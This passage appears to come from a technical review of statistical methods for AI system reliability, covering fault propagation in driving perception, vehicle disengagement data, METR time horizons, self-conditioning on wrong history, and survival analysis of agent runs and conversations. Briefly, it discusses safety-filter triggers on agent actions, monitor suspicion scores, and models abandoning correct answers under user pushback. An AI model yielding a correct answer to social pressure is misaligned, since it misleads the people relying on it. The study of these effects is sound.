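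To simplify the model, faults are assumed to spread only from one stage to the next, so a fault never makes the same module more likely to fail again and never travels backwards. This suits a perception system better than an agent, which may reread its own mistakes. Modules in the same stage are also assumed to be independent given the external conditions, but the intensity has no term for those conditions. If fog causes primary faults in two successive stages, the model can fit the cluster only as propagation, which makes α too large. Pan, Zhang and colleagues defend the constant primary rate by citing strict vehicle safety standards, which may keep the rate low but can hardly stop it from changing with the weather.

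### Sorting primary from propagated faults

Nobody can observe which faults are propagated, but the model gives the probability that each one was. Suppose the downstream module in the numerical test has a fault, and the upstream modules had faults 1 and 5 time units earlier. The recent upstream fault adds 0.09 × exp(−0.3) = 0.067 to the primary intensity of 0.5, and the older one adds 0.09 × exp(−1.5) = 0.020, for a total of 0.587. The probability that the downstream fault is primary is therefore 0.5/0.587 = 85%. The probability that the recent upstream fault triggered it is 11%, and the probability that the older one did is 3%.

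This calculation requires the values of λ⁰, α and β, which the analyst is trying to estimate. The usual solution is the expectation-maximization algorithm. It starts with a guess at the values and uses them to calculate the probabilities for every fault. It then updates the values, counting each probability as a fraction of a fault. The new λ⁰, for example, is the sum of every fault's probability of being primary, divided by the length of the record. The algorithm repeats these two steps until the values barely change.

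This is slow on a long record because the algorithm has to pair each downstream fault with every earlier upstream fault. Pan, Zhang and colleagues cut the record into blocks and consider only pairs within the same block, a method called composite likelihood. This saves a lot of time but misses cases where a fault in one block triggers a fault in a later one. In the numerical test, these cases make up about 32% of propagated faults when blocks are 10 time units long and about 7% when they are 50. The table gives average estimates from 100 simulated records, each 5,000 time units long.

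| Block length | Primary rate (true value 0.5) | α, first upstream module (true value 0.3) | α, second upstream module (true value 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocks | 0.481 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| 50 | 0.494 | 0.281 | 0.282 |
| 20 | 0.512 | 0.261 | 0.260 |
| 10 | 0.533 | 0.251 | 0.250 |

As the blocks get shorter, the method misclassifies more propagated faults as primary ones. The method without blocks is also slightly biased, since its average of 0.481 is further from 0.5 than chance would explain over 100 records. Pan, Zhang and colleagues used a rank test of the estimation errors to choose blocks of 50 for all four record lengths they tried, from 500 to 5,000. But the influence of a fault faded at the same speed in every test, and 50 is 15 times 1/β. The blocks would presumably have to be longer where faults have longer effects.

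### The driving simulation

The numerical test generates its data from the model itself, so it can only show whether the estimation works. For a more realistic test, Pan, Zhang and colleagues used a physics-based driving simulator and a program that corrupts the messages between modules, for example by adding noise to images or deleting lidar points. They injected faults into the two detection modules and recorded when the vehicle then failed to locate an object. They set the injection probabilities to imitate published performance in bad weather: 0.40 for image detection and 0.25 for lidar detection in snow, and 0.60 for both in fog.

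Each of the seven scenarios had 30 drives of 200 seconds. The model learned from the first 180 seconds and forecast the number of faults in the last 20. The comparison models were a constant-rate Poisson process and two standard software reliability curves, none of which uses information about the upstream modules.

All the models forecast about equally well in the four scenarios with steady conditions. The new model did clearly better in the other three, where the injections came in bursts, from 50 to 100 seconds and again from 150 to 200 seconds. Pan, Zhang and colleagues take this as support for modelling propagation.

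The comparison is a less demanding test than it looks. The forecast period lies entirely within the second burst, whereas injections cover only 80 of the 180 seconds before the forecast period. If location faults occurred only during bursts, a constant-rate model would forecast 44% of the true number. Any method that accounted for the recent increase would beat it, even without modeling propagation. The forecasting formula also does not specify whether the model receives the actual upstream faults from the last 20 seconds, which would be a large advantage. A Poisson regression with the recent number of upstream faults as a covariate would have been a fairer baseline.

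The steady scenarios also suggest that accurate forecasts are weak evidence about propagation. Faults presumably spread between modules there too, but a model that ignored this forecast almost as well. The simulator allows a better test, because the experimenter knows which faults were injected and could compare them with the model's probabilities. The results for these drives cover only the forecasts. They also stop at the location fault, so estimating the chance that such a fault leads to a crash would require another model.

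### Fault trees and the missing clock

Safety engineers have long used fault trees to show how faults combine. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards, through AND and OR gates, to the faults that could produce it. In a simple tree for the perception system, the vehicle loses an object if both detection modules miss it or if the module that combines their results has a fault. With invented probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04 for the two misses and 0.001 for the combining module, the probability of losing the object is about 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.001 = 0.003. The tree shows both routes to the failure and the benefit of a second sensor. (Multiplying the first two probabilities assumes that the misses are independent, and fog would break that assumption.)

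An ordinary fault tree doesn't represent time, so it treats a missed detection that lasts a twentieth of a second the same as one that lasts five seconds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a single missed detection may be harmless, while repeated misses as a vehicle approaches an obstacle can cause a collision. They therefore adapt the fault tree so that its nodes can be patterns of faults over time.

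In one example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second should brake gently for a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. Faults interrupt the braking, and the car may speed up again during an interruption. Two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds lead to a collision at 6 metres per second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment can cause the same impact. Interruptions that total less than 1.97 seconds can't cause a collision, whenever they occur. If the approach is divided into 150 steps of a tenth of a second, a collision requires an interruption in at least 19 of them.

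This makes the clustering of faults more important than their average number. Suppose a detector misses the stationary vehicle in 5% of steps, and every miss interrupts the braking. If the misses are independent, only about 1 approach in 5,000 reaches the threshold of 19 missed steps. If the detector misses the vehicle throughout 1 approach in 20 and never misses it otherwise, the average is still 5% of steps, but 1 approach in 20 reaches the threshold.

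The triggering model accounts for time through β, but it has no threshold. Every upstream fault adds the same amount to the intensity, whether it is an isolated miss or the nineteenth in a row. A faulted state that tracks the time since it was entered is a more natural model for a failure that depends on how long a condition lasts.

### Disengagements on California roads

The best-known field data on recurring events in AI systems come from road tests of automated vehicles. California requires manufacturers to report every disengagement, in which a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode because the system asks the driver to take over or the driver decides to.

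Whether a disengagement counts as a failure depends on what is being studied. If the study asks whether the vehicle can drive without help, the disengagement is the failure. If it asks about crashes, the disengagement is an intermediate event that is hard to interpret, because the driver takes over to prevent a crash. A low rate of crashes after disengagements would therefore not show that the situations were harmless. The number of disengagements also depends on the driver. A nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car, and, as Pan, Hong and Xie note, dangerous behaviour goes uncounted if nobody takes over.

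The first full statistical analysis of these events was Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. It covers four manufacturers from December 2017, when the reports began to include exact dates, to November 2019. In that time 482 vehicles drove about 4.3 million miles and had 479 disengagements. The intensity for vehicle i on day t is

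λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the vehicle's mileage that day in thousands of miles. The baseline λ₀(t) is then the number of events per 1,000 miles, and a falling baseline means that the system is becoming more reliable. (The reports give only monthly mileage, so the analysis spreads it evenly over the days.)

Hong, Min and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall. Over the two years, the fitted rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 events per 1,000 miles at Waymo, from 0.2 to 0.05 at Cruise and from 10 to 0.1 at Pony AI. At Zoox it stayed at about 0.6. The evidence for the steep fall at Pony AI is weak, because all its events in the first 200 days came from two vehicles with low mileage.

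They also tested for frailty among each manufacturer's vehicles and found almost none. However, Cruise had only about one event for every two vehicles, which leaves little chance of detecting frailty among them.

### The same events, counted by month

In 2026, Pan, Hong and Xie analyzed the 479 events again with a simpler model. They counted each manufacturer's events by month and fitted a Poisson regression in which the expected count is proportional to the miles driven and the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month. They then checked for overdispersion, which is when counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

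In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. If a manufacturer expects 9 events a month, the count should typically differ from 9 by about 3. To measure excess variance, the analyst squares the difference between each month's observed and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, adds up the results and divides the total by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. The result, φ, should be close to 1 if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. If φ is 2, the variance is twice what was expected, and the standard errors should be multiplied by √2.

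The intervals in the table follow from the published estimates after this correction.

| Manufacturer | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | φ | Change in rate per month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% (−5.1 to +1.0) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% (−9.1 to −4.7) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% (−20.4 to −6.2) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% (−3.6 to +5.5) |

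Waymo had by far the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, while Zoox's rate was seven times as high. The rates are still a poor basis for ranking the software, because Cruise and Zoox tested in San Francisco and the data don't record road type, speed or vehicle model.

Cruise and Pony AI still show an improvement after the correction. The fall of 7% a month at Cruise adds up to about four fifths over the period, much as in the original analysis. The trend at Waymo was borderline significant before the correction and is no longer significant after it; the data are now compatible with a modest improvement or none. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend that an operator in this position keep monitoring and not report progress.

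That is sensible advice, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding. The new model allows only a constant percentage change, and in the original analysis a flexible curve fitted the data much better than the standard ones did for Waymo and Pony AI, the two manufacturers with a high φ. Some of the apparent overdispersion may therefore come from fitting a simple trend to an irregular history. The reanalysis is also not an independent check, because Yili Hong is an author of both analyses and of the propagation model.

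The high φ at Waymo is compatible with the earlier result that its vehicles hardly differed, because a new software version or a change of routes can affect the whole fleet in the same month. Events would then increase together across all vehicles, and none would stand out. The correction enlarges the standard errors whatever the cause, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

Events that trigger other events also cause overdispersion, but weak triggering is hard to detect in monthly totals. In the numerical test of the propagation model, each upstream fault triggers 0.3 downstream faults on average, and the variance of the downstream count over a long period is only 1.06 times its mean. Nearly a fifth of the downstream faults are propagated, but an analyst with only the totals would find a φ close to 1 and might conclude that the faults were independent. To detect the triggering, the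 analyst would need the time of each fault in both modules.

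## Whether a first fault raises the risk or reveals it

Runs that have had a fault often fail at a higher rate than runs that have not. The fault may have done damage, for example by leaving a wrong value in a file that the agent reads later, or it may only have revealed that the run was on a hard task where failure was likely from the start. Preventing or repairing faults prevents failures if the faults do damage, but not if they only reveal a hard task, although a fault is still a useful warning in that case. Estimates of the transition-specific hazards don't show which explanation is right, because under either one the hazard of failure is higher after a fault than before it.

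### A fault that does nothing

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. A run on an easy task has a 0.01 chance of a fault at step 1 and, independently, a 0.01 chance of failure at step 2. On a hard task both chances are 0.10. The fault has no effect on whether the run fails. On average, 200,000 runs turn out as follows.

| Runs | Number | Failures at step 2 | Chance of failure |
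|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, fault | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Easy task, no fault | 99,000 | 990 | 0.01 |
| Hard task, fault | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Hard task, no fault | 90,000 | 9,000 | 0.10 |
| All with a fault | 11,000 | 1,010 | 0.0918 |
| All without a fault | 189,000 | 9,990 | 0.0529 |

Failure is 1.74 times as likely after a fault, because 91% of the runs with a fault are on hard tasks, compared with 48% of the runs without one. Even if every fault were prevented, there would still be 11,000 failures.

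More generally, if each task has its own chance p of both events, the chance of failure after a fault is

(mean of p²) / (mean of p) = m × (1 + c²)

where m is the mean of p and c is its standard deviation divided by its mean. Here m is 0.055 and c² is 0.67. The more the tasks differ, the worse a harmless fault looks.

An unmeasured difference in difficulty is called a frailty. In the usual frailty model, each task or run has its own multiplier Z, and its hazard for every transition is Z times a common hazard. A high Z makes both faults and failures more likely, so runs in the faulted state have a higher average Z than those in the normal state. The other explanation, which econometricians call state dependence, is that entering the faulted state itself changes the hazard. Both can be present at once.

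If the frailty belongs to the task, it helps to compare runs of the same task. In the table, runs on easy tasks fail equally often with and without a fault, and so do runs on hard tasks. Separate matrices for each task category similarly restored the expected order of SafetyDrift's risk levels. But frailty can also differ between runs of the same task. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may be more prone to both faults and failure for the rest of the run, and comparing finished runs can't fully rule that out.

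### The dispute over time horizons

Frailty is also at the centre of a dispute about whether an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives agents software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled human. It then fits a curve for the share of tasks that an agent completes,

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the human time, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls around h. METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

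Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, read this curve as a survival curve. He found that a constant hazard per minute a human would need for the task explained METR's data well, which would give each agent a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to the data:

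S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ]

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were significantly below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, against 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a constant hazard implies 93% success on six-minute tasks and 6% on four-hour tasks. With κ at 0.6, the figures are 84% and 20%. Ord also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, but their estimates of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

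Zhao's objection, that a curve across tasks mixes easy and hard ones, applies to both of Ord's readings. The preprint makes it exact by giving each task a frailty Z, so that a run succeeds with probability

exp[−Z × (t/s)^k]

where k describes how the hazard changes within a task. Averaging over tasks with different Z flattens the curve. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with a given κ can arise from any k at or above κ, and METR's curve from any k at or above β. Hamilton's 0.6 therefore establishes only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53. Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper that averaging constant hazards would look like a decline.

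### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of a task supply the missing information. If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance for one:

exp[−2Z × (t/s)^k] = exp[−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k]

The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. So the curve for both runs succeeding is the single-run curve shifted to shorter tasks, and k can be calculated from the size of the shift. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation, but anyone can check this step by hand. The table applies this result to an invented agent with a one-hour horizon and β = 0.8.

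| k | Hazard within a task | One run succeeds on one-hour tasks | Both runs succeed on one-hour tasks | Length at which both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 50% | 33% | 25 minutes |
| 1 | constant | 50% | 36% | 30 minutes |
| 2 | rises | 50% | 43% | 42 minutes |

If two runs of the same task usually end the same way, the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty. Those differences flatten the single-run curve, so the hazard within each task must rise more steeply than the curve shows. If the hazard is constant, the two-run horizon is exactly half the single-run horizon.

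The estimate assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together on a faulty server would tend to fail together, which would bias the estimate towards a rising hazard, so Zhao repeats the comparison using only runs from different batches. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not change that. Random errors in the human times would bias the estimate towards a falling hazard. Interpreting k as a change in the hazard during a run also requires the untestable assumption that a long task behaves like a short one continued.

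METR has published two overlapping sets of individual run results, with 170 and 228 tasks. In Zhao's main analyses, no model in either set has a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above one, which would indicate a falling hazard. The table counts the leading models whose interval is entirely below one, which would indicate a rising hazard.

| Runs compared | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
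| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that humans had actually timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the first set, the estimate of 1/k from different batches is 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54). At that value, the task length at which both of its runs succeed half the time would be only about a fifth shorter than its single-run horizon.

These results give little support to the claim that hazards fall within a task. The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than the first row suggests, because it disappears in the second set when the analysis uses only measured human times. Zhao also didn't correct for the large number of intervals. And k above 1 may mean only that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and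 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an agent than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

METR's data record how each run ended but not what went wrong along the way, so even if we were certain that the hazard rose, this would not show that early faults cause later failures.

### Wrong answers placed in the history

An experimenter who inserts faults decides which runs get them, so frailty can't explain a difference in what follows. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on a task simple enough to score at every turn. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

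Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn but became less accurate over later turns. Even the best of the smaller ones, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The cause could be the growing length of the conversation or the wrong answers accumulating in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so one wrong total doesn't automatically make every later answer wrong. For example, if the history gives a total of 10 where 12 is correct and the next number is −5, an answer of 5 counts as correct.

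With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length matters. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect. But accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Limiting the context to the most recent turns reduced the problem, but asking the model to check its earlier answers did not reliably reduce it.

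The Qwen3 models that reason before they answer showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier totals. Prompting the ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not prevent the effect.

A mistake can also do lasting damage without causing new ones. In the preprint *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process a long series of records and number each one. Without interference, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in its history, at about step 100, to 10 more than the true count. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs. By Sinha and colleagues' scoring, the model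 would have made no further mistakes in the uncorrected runs, because each later number was one more than the last. A study that counts new mistakes could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same fault from a study that counts wrong final results.

Serval's records also show how a hazard can rise because the later steps are harder. The model had to recognise records it had already seen, and its hazard of a first mistake on this task rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. But it did not get worse at recognising repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, missing 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after. The increase in hazard came from false alarms and from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which mostly occurred late in the run.

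### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Nobody appears to have repeated the running-total experiment on models released in 2026. The closest test of newer models is in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these, and asked for a new solution. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models, averaged over four mathematics contests.

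| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The open models still showed the effect when the draft was explicitly labelled as wrong. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to a number puzzle and found that attempts made with the wrong draft in context resembled it more than fresh attempts did. *Pigeonholing* (2026) likewise reports performance losses of 10% to 62% from bad context, and the models became more susceptible as the number of earlier mistakes grew.

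The losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are small, and the contests had only 60 problems. With one wrong draft, the change in GPT-5's score ranged from a gain of 1 point in one contest to a loss of 6 in another. The loss for Qwen3-32B is harder to reconcile with the running-total task, where reasoning fully protected the same family of models. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A model can add the next number without thinking about its earlier mistakes, but Cheng and colleagues' instructions made it study a wrong solution to the problem it had to solve. An agent that debugs its own code must also study a wrong solution.

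### What the history says and what the world contains

An agent's mistake stays in the history that the model reads, and it may also change a file or a database. In the running-total experiment, a mistake can affect later steps only through the history, so judging how far the result applies to agents requires other evidence.

Sinha and colleagues searched existing annotations of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) has a similar category, "history error accumulation", for early mistakes that persist and distort later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that one cannot tell from labels based on finished transcripts whether something caused a failure or only accompanied it. They recommend stopping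 a run partway, changing only the suspect part of the history, and letting the agent continue from the same state.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) carried out such an experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In the first part, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by querying tools. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They left that value in the grid and edited only the agent's history, and one of the two models then took over. They measured the share of the next few unfinished entries that were correct at the end.

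| History shown to the model | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Unedited, apart from padding | 50.1% |
| Neutral note added | 50.6% |
| Note added that names the mistake and gives the right value | 65.8% |
| Mistake rewritten as the right action, already done | 43.7% |

Erasing the mistake from the history made the results worse, because the grid still contained it. The model may have treated the entry as finished and not returned to it. But most of the loss occurred at other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that.

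The second part comes closer to inserting a fault. The researchers stopped 65 runs just after the agent changed a database. They either kept the change or undid it, and showed the model either the original success message or a message that the operation had failed. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Database | Success message | Failure message |
|---|---|---|
| Change present | 48.8% | 38.5% |
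| Change absent | 28.5% | 45.4% |

The upper left cell shows runs without a fault. Success is only 3.5 points lower when the change fails and the message reports it, but about 20 points lower when the change fails silently. The comparisons start from the same 65 tasks, stopped at the same step, so task difficulty cannot explain the gap, and the silent fault itself lowered the success rate. This agrees with Kraishan's finding that agents notice reported faults much more often than plausible wrong values.

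Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the second part with six more models. The effect of the success message depended on the state of the database in six of the eight models overall, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6, at the strict 97.5% level. One weakness is that the two messages differ in more than whether they are true. The failure message states that no data changed, whereas the success message is whatever the application normally returns.

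Such experiments also depend on restoring the stopped run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent, tools that failed at random, and saved states whose checksums matched. With a 5% failure rate, the restored run differed from the original continuation in 9 of 24 states, and with a 20% rate it differed in 20. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved state did not include the current position in the random number sequence. When the researchers added it, all 24 matched.

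### Inserted mistakes and natural ones

A randomly inserted mistake is often one the model would not have made. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents based on small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, and more so with each further failure. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that showing a model a failed move it would not otherwise have chosen can induce it to make that move. But when the move was a mistake the model was already likely to make, the model repeated it less often after seeing it fail than when the attempt was deleted, although much of the repetition remained. Experiments that insert arbitrary mistakes may therefore overstate the harm done by a model's own mistakes.

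*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested whether small models solve more programming problems by repairing their failed programs or by starting afresh. Starting afresh worked better overall. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 6.1 percentage points fewer problems by repairing its programs than by starting afresh, even when it first wrote down why they had failed. At 7 billion parameters, repairing programs this way solved as many problems as starting afresh but used 2.5 times as many output tokens. These models are far smaller than those in current commercial agents.

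Wang and colleagues propose inserting a false premise or an outdated tool response at a chosen stage of randomly selected runs, with unaltered runs as controls. An experimenter could make the faults realistic by reusing mistakes the same agent made in other runs of the same task. Zhao suggests adding repeated runs of one task that stop at several points, which would show how the hazard changes within that task without relying on comparisons between tasks of different lengths.

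## Faults and triggers that the system produces by its own behaviour

When an experimenter inserts a fault, we know that the run did not cause it, but in ordinary use an agent produces many of its own intermediate events. A filter triggers because the agent tried something, and what it tried depends on everything that happened earlier in the run. Researchers can still use triggers in a model, but this dependence limits what they can conclude.

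### External and internal covariates

Kalbfleisch and Prentice's *The Statistical Analysis of Failure Time Data* distinguishes two kinds of covariates that change over time. An external covariate, such as fog on a test route, takes its course whether or not the subject fails. An internal covariate, such as a patient's blood pressure or the number of filter triggers in a run, comes from the subject itself and exists only while the subject continues. Once a run has failed, it has no trigger count at the next step. Some measurements can be of either kind. A server's load is external to a run if other users cause it and internal if the agent's own calls do.

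Both kinds can go into a regression for the hazard, because the hazard at step 8 depends only on what the runs still going have recorded by then. Gorfine and colleagues show this by splitting the likelihood of the data into three factors: one for how the covariate changes, one for the transitions, and one for censoring. If the first and third factors carry no information about the transition hazards, the analyst can ignore them and estimate the hazard of failure after a trigger without explaining why triggers occur.

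A survival curve is meaningful for an external covariate. For example, it can show how likely a vehicle is to get through ten hours of fog. But given that a run's trigger count is 0 up to step 4 and 2 from step 5 to step 10, its chance of getting through the first nine steps is 1, because a run must get through step 9 to have a trigger count at step 10. Multiplying the chances of surviving each step along that path gives a smaller number, but that number doesn't describe the survival of any group of runs. Analysts have nevertheless extended the Kaplan-Meier curve to covariates that change over time. Martinussen, Knudsen and Rytgaard (2026), in *Debiased inference for stochastic treatment interventions with survival outcomes*, cite critics who find that such curves have no proper causal interpretation except in unrealistic cases.

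A forecast therefore has to allow for how the covariate may change. Suppose that at each step, a run that has not yet had a trigger has a 0.15 chance of getting one and a 0.02 chance of failing, and that the chance of failing rises to 0.10 after the first trigger. The risk of failure over the next five steps is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, if we hold the trigger count at zero, and 18.5% if we let triggers occur at their usual rate.

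### Three ways to make a forecast

The second of those figures comes from a multi-state model with an unflagged and a flagged state. The model treats the internal covariate as part of the process, with its own hazard of onset. It assumes that the states, together with any history the analyst has added to the hazards, capture everything in the past that matters. The analyst can represent a count of triggers with states for zero, one, two, and three or more. A continuous measurement, such as a monitor's suspicion score, can be divided into bands. Gorfine and colleagues suggest this for markers of bone health in a study of fractures. The drawback is that each possible transition needs its own hazard. Four bands, with moves possible between any two of them and from each to failure and to completion, need 20 hazards.

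A joint model keeps the measurement continuous. Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos (2026), in *Extended Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data*, describe the usual form, which links two submodels. For a suspicion score, the first could be a straight line for each run,

m(t) = (β₀ + b₀) + (β₁ + b₁) × t

where β₀ and β₁ are averages over all runs, and b₀ and b₁ are random effects, the run's own departures from those averages. Recorded scores scatter around the line. The second submodel is the hazard of failure,

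h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α × m(t))

If α is 0.5, a run whose underlying score is 2 points higher has e¹ ≈ 2.7 times the hazard. The analyst can also make the hazard depend on the score's current slope, its change over the last few steps, or its average over a period. A score that has been 3 throughout and a score that has just risen from 1 to 3 have the same current value but different slopes. *The R package LSJM for fitting location-scale joint models* (Courcoul, Jacqmin-Gadda and Barbieri, 2026) adds the size of the score's fluctuations as another option. The package also handles an illness-death model in which the intermediate state is known only to have begun between two checks.

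A joint model can update its forecast with each new score. It assumes that the submodels have the right shape and that the measurements and the failure are independent given the random effects. Both assumptions may fail for agents. For example, an agent may drop its plan as soon as it is blocked, but a smooth line fitted to its earlier scores would predict that the suspicious behaviour continues.

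Landmarking avoids modelling the covariate's future values. The analyst starts from the runs still going at a chosen step, as in the earlier comparison of flagged and unflagged runs, but here groups them by trigger count and counts how many in each group fail within a fixed period afterwards. The table shows 1,000 invented runs, of which 800 are still going after step 5 and 500 after step 10.

| Triggers so far | Going after step 5 | Failed by step 10 | Going after step 10 | Failed by step 15 |
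|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | 28 (5%) | 260 | 13 (5%) |
| 1 | 160 | 24 (15%) | 140 | 14 (10%) |
| 2 or more | 80 | 28 (35%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

A run with two triggers after step 5 has a forecast risk of 35%. If it is still running after step 10 and still has two triggers, its risk over the next five steps is 20%. The risk may be lower because the most failure-prone runs have already failed, or because agents found an approved route after their early blocks. The table can't distinguish between these explanations, but we can forecast the risk without knowing which is right.

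A run with a first trigger at step 4 and a second at step 7 belongs in the one-trigger row at the first landmark and the two-trigger row at the second. Later triggers never count towards an earlier forecast, which avoids immortal-time bias. Completed runs stay in the denominator as runs that did not fail, so the percentages are cumulative incidences. If some logs broke off during the five steps, the analyst would need to give extra weight to similar runs with known outcomes, as in the regressions that Gorfine and colleagues describe.

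Landmarking discards data, and its forecasts at different steps can be inconsistent with any single process. Neither is a serious drawback for an operator who wants to know which runs to inspect now.

### Does drift protect a conversation?

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies survival analysis to 36,951 turns of conversation with nine language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions come from MT-Consistency, a benchmark of 700 questions in 39 subjects. Each conversation starts with a correct answer. The user then objects up to eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or by claiming to be an expert. The event is the first wrong answer, and conversations that stay correct for eight rounds are censored.

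The main covariates measure drift, which is how far the meaning of the conversation moves. A program converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the drift between two prompts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Prompt-to-prompt drift compares the current prompt with the previous one. Cumulative drift is the sum of all prompt-to-prompt drifts so far. A third measure compares the current prompt with the whole preceding conversation.

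In a Cox proportional hazards regression, abrupt drift between prompts raised the hazard of a wrong answer. The hazard ratio per unit of drift was about 4.6 for GPT-4o, 3.2 for Llama 4 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5. Cumulative drift lowered the hazard for every model, with ratios of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has survived several shifts adapts to them, or that the pressure on it decays.

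The hazard ratios can't be explained by longer conversations accumulating more drift, because a Cox model with time-varying covariates compares conversations at the same round, when all of them have lasted equally long. But the comparison can still be misleading because it includes only the conversations that have survived to that round. Suppose half of all conversations are robust, with a 0.01 chance of a wrong answer at each round, and half are fragile, with a 0.20 chance. A large shift triples both chances for that round only. At round 2, 1,000 conversations get a small shift and 1,000 get a large one. At round 3, all get the same small shift.

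| Shift at round 2 | Still correct after round 2 | Of which fragile | First wrong answer at round 3 | Hazard at round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 895 | 400 | 85 | 9.5% |
| Large | 685 | 200 | 45 | 6.5% |

No model has adapted, but the conversations with more cumulative drift have about 0.7 times the hazard of the others at round 3 because the large shift removed most of the fragile ones. If abrupt drift does harm, as the paper reports, some selection of this kind is almost unavoidable, and the paper's models have no frailty term to account for it. Selection may not explain the whole effect, particularly for ratios as low as 0.2.

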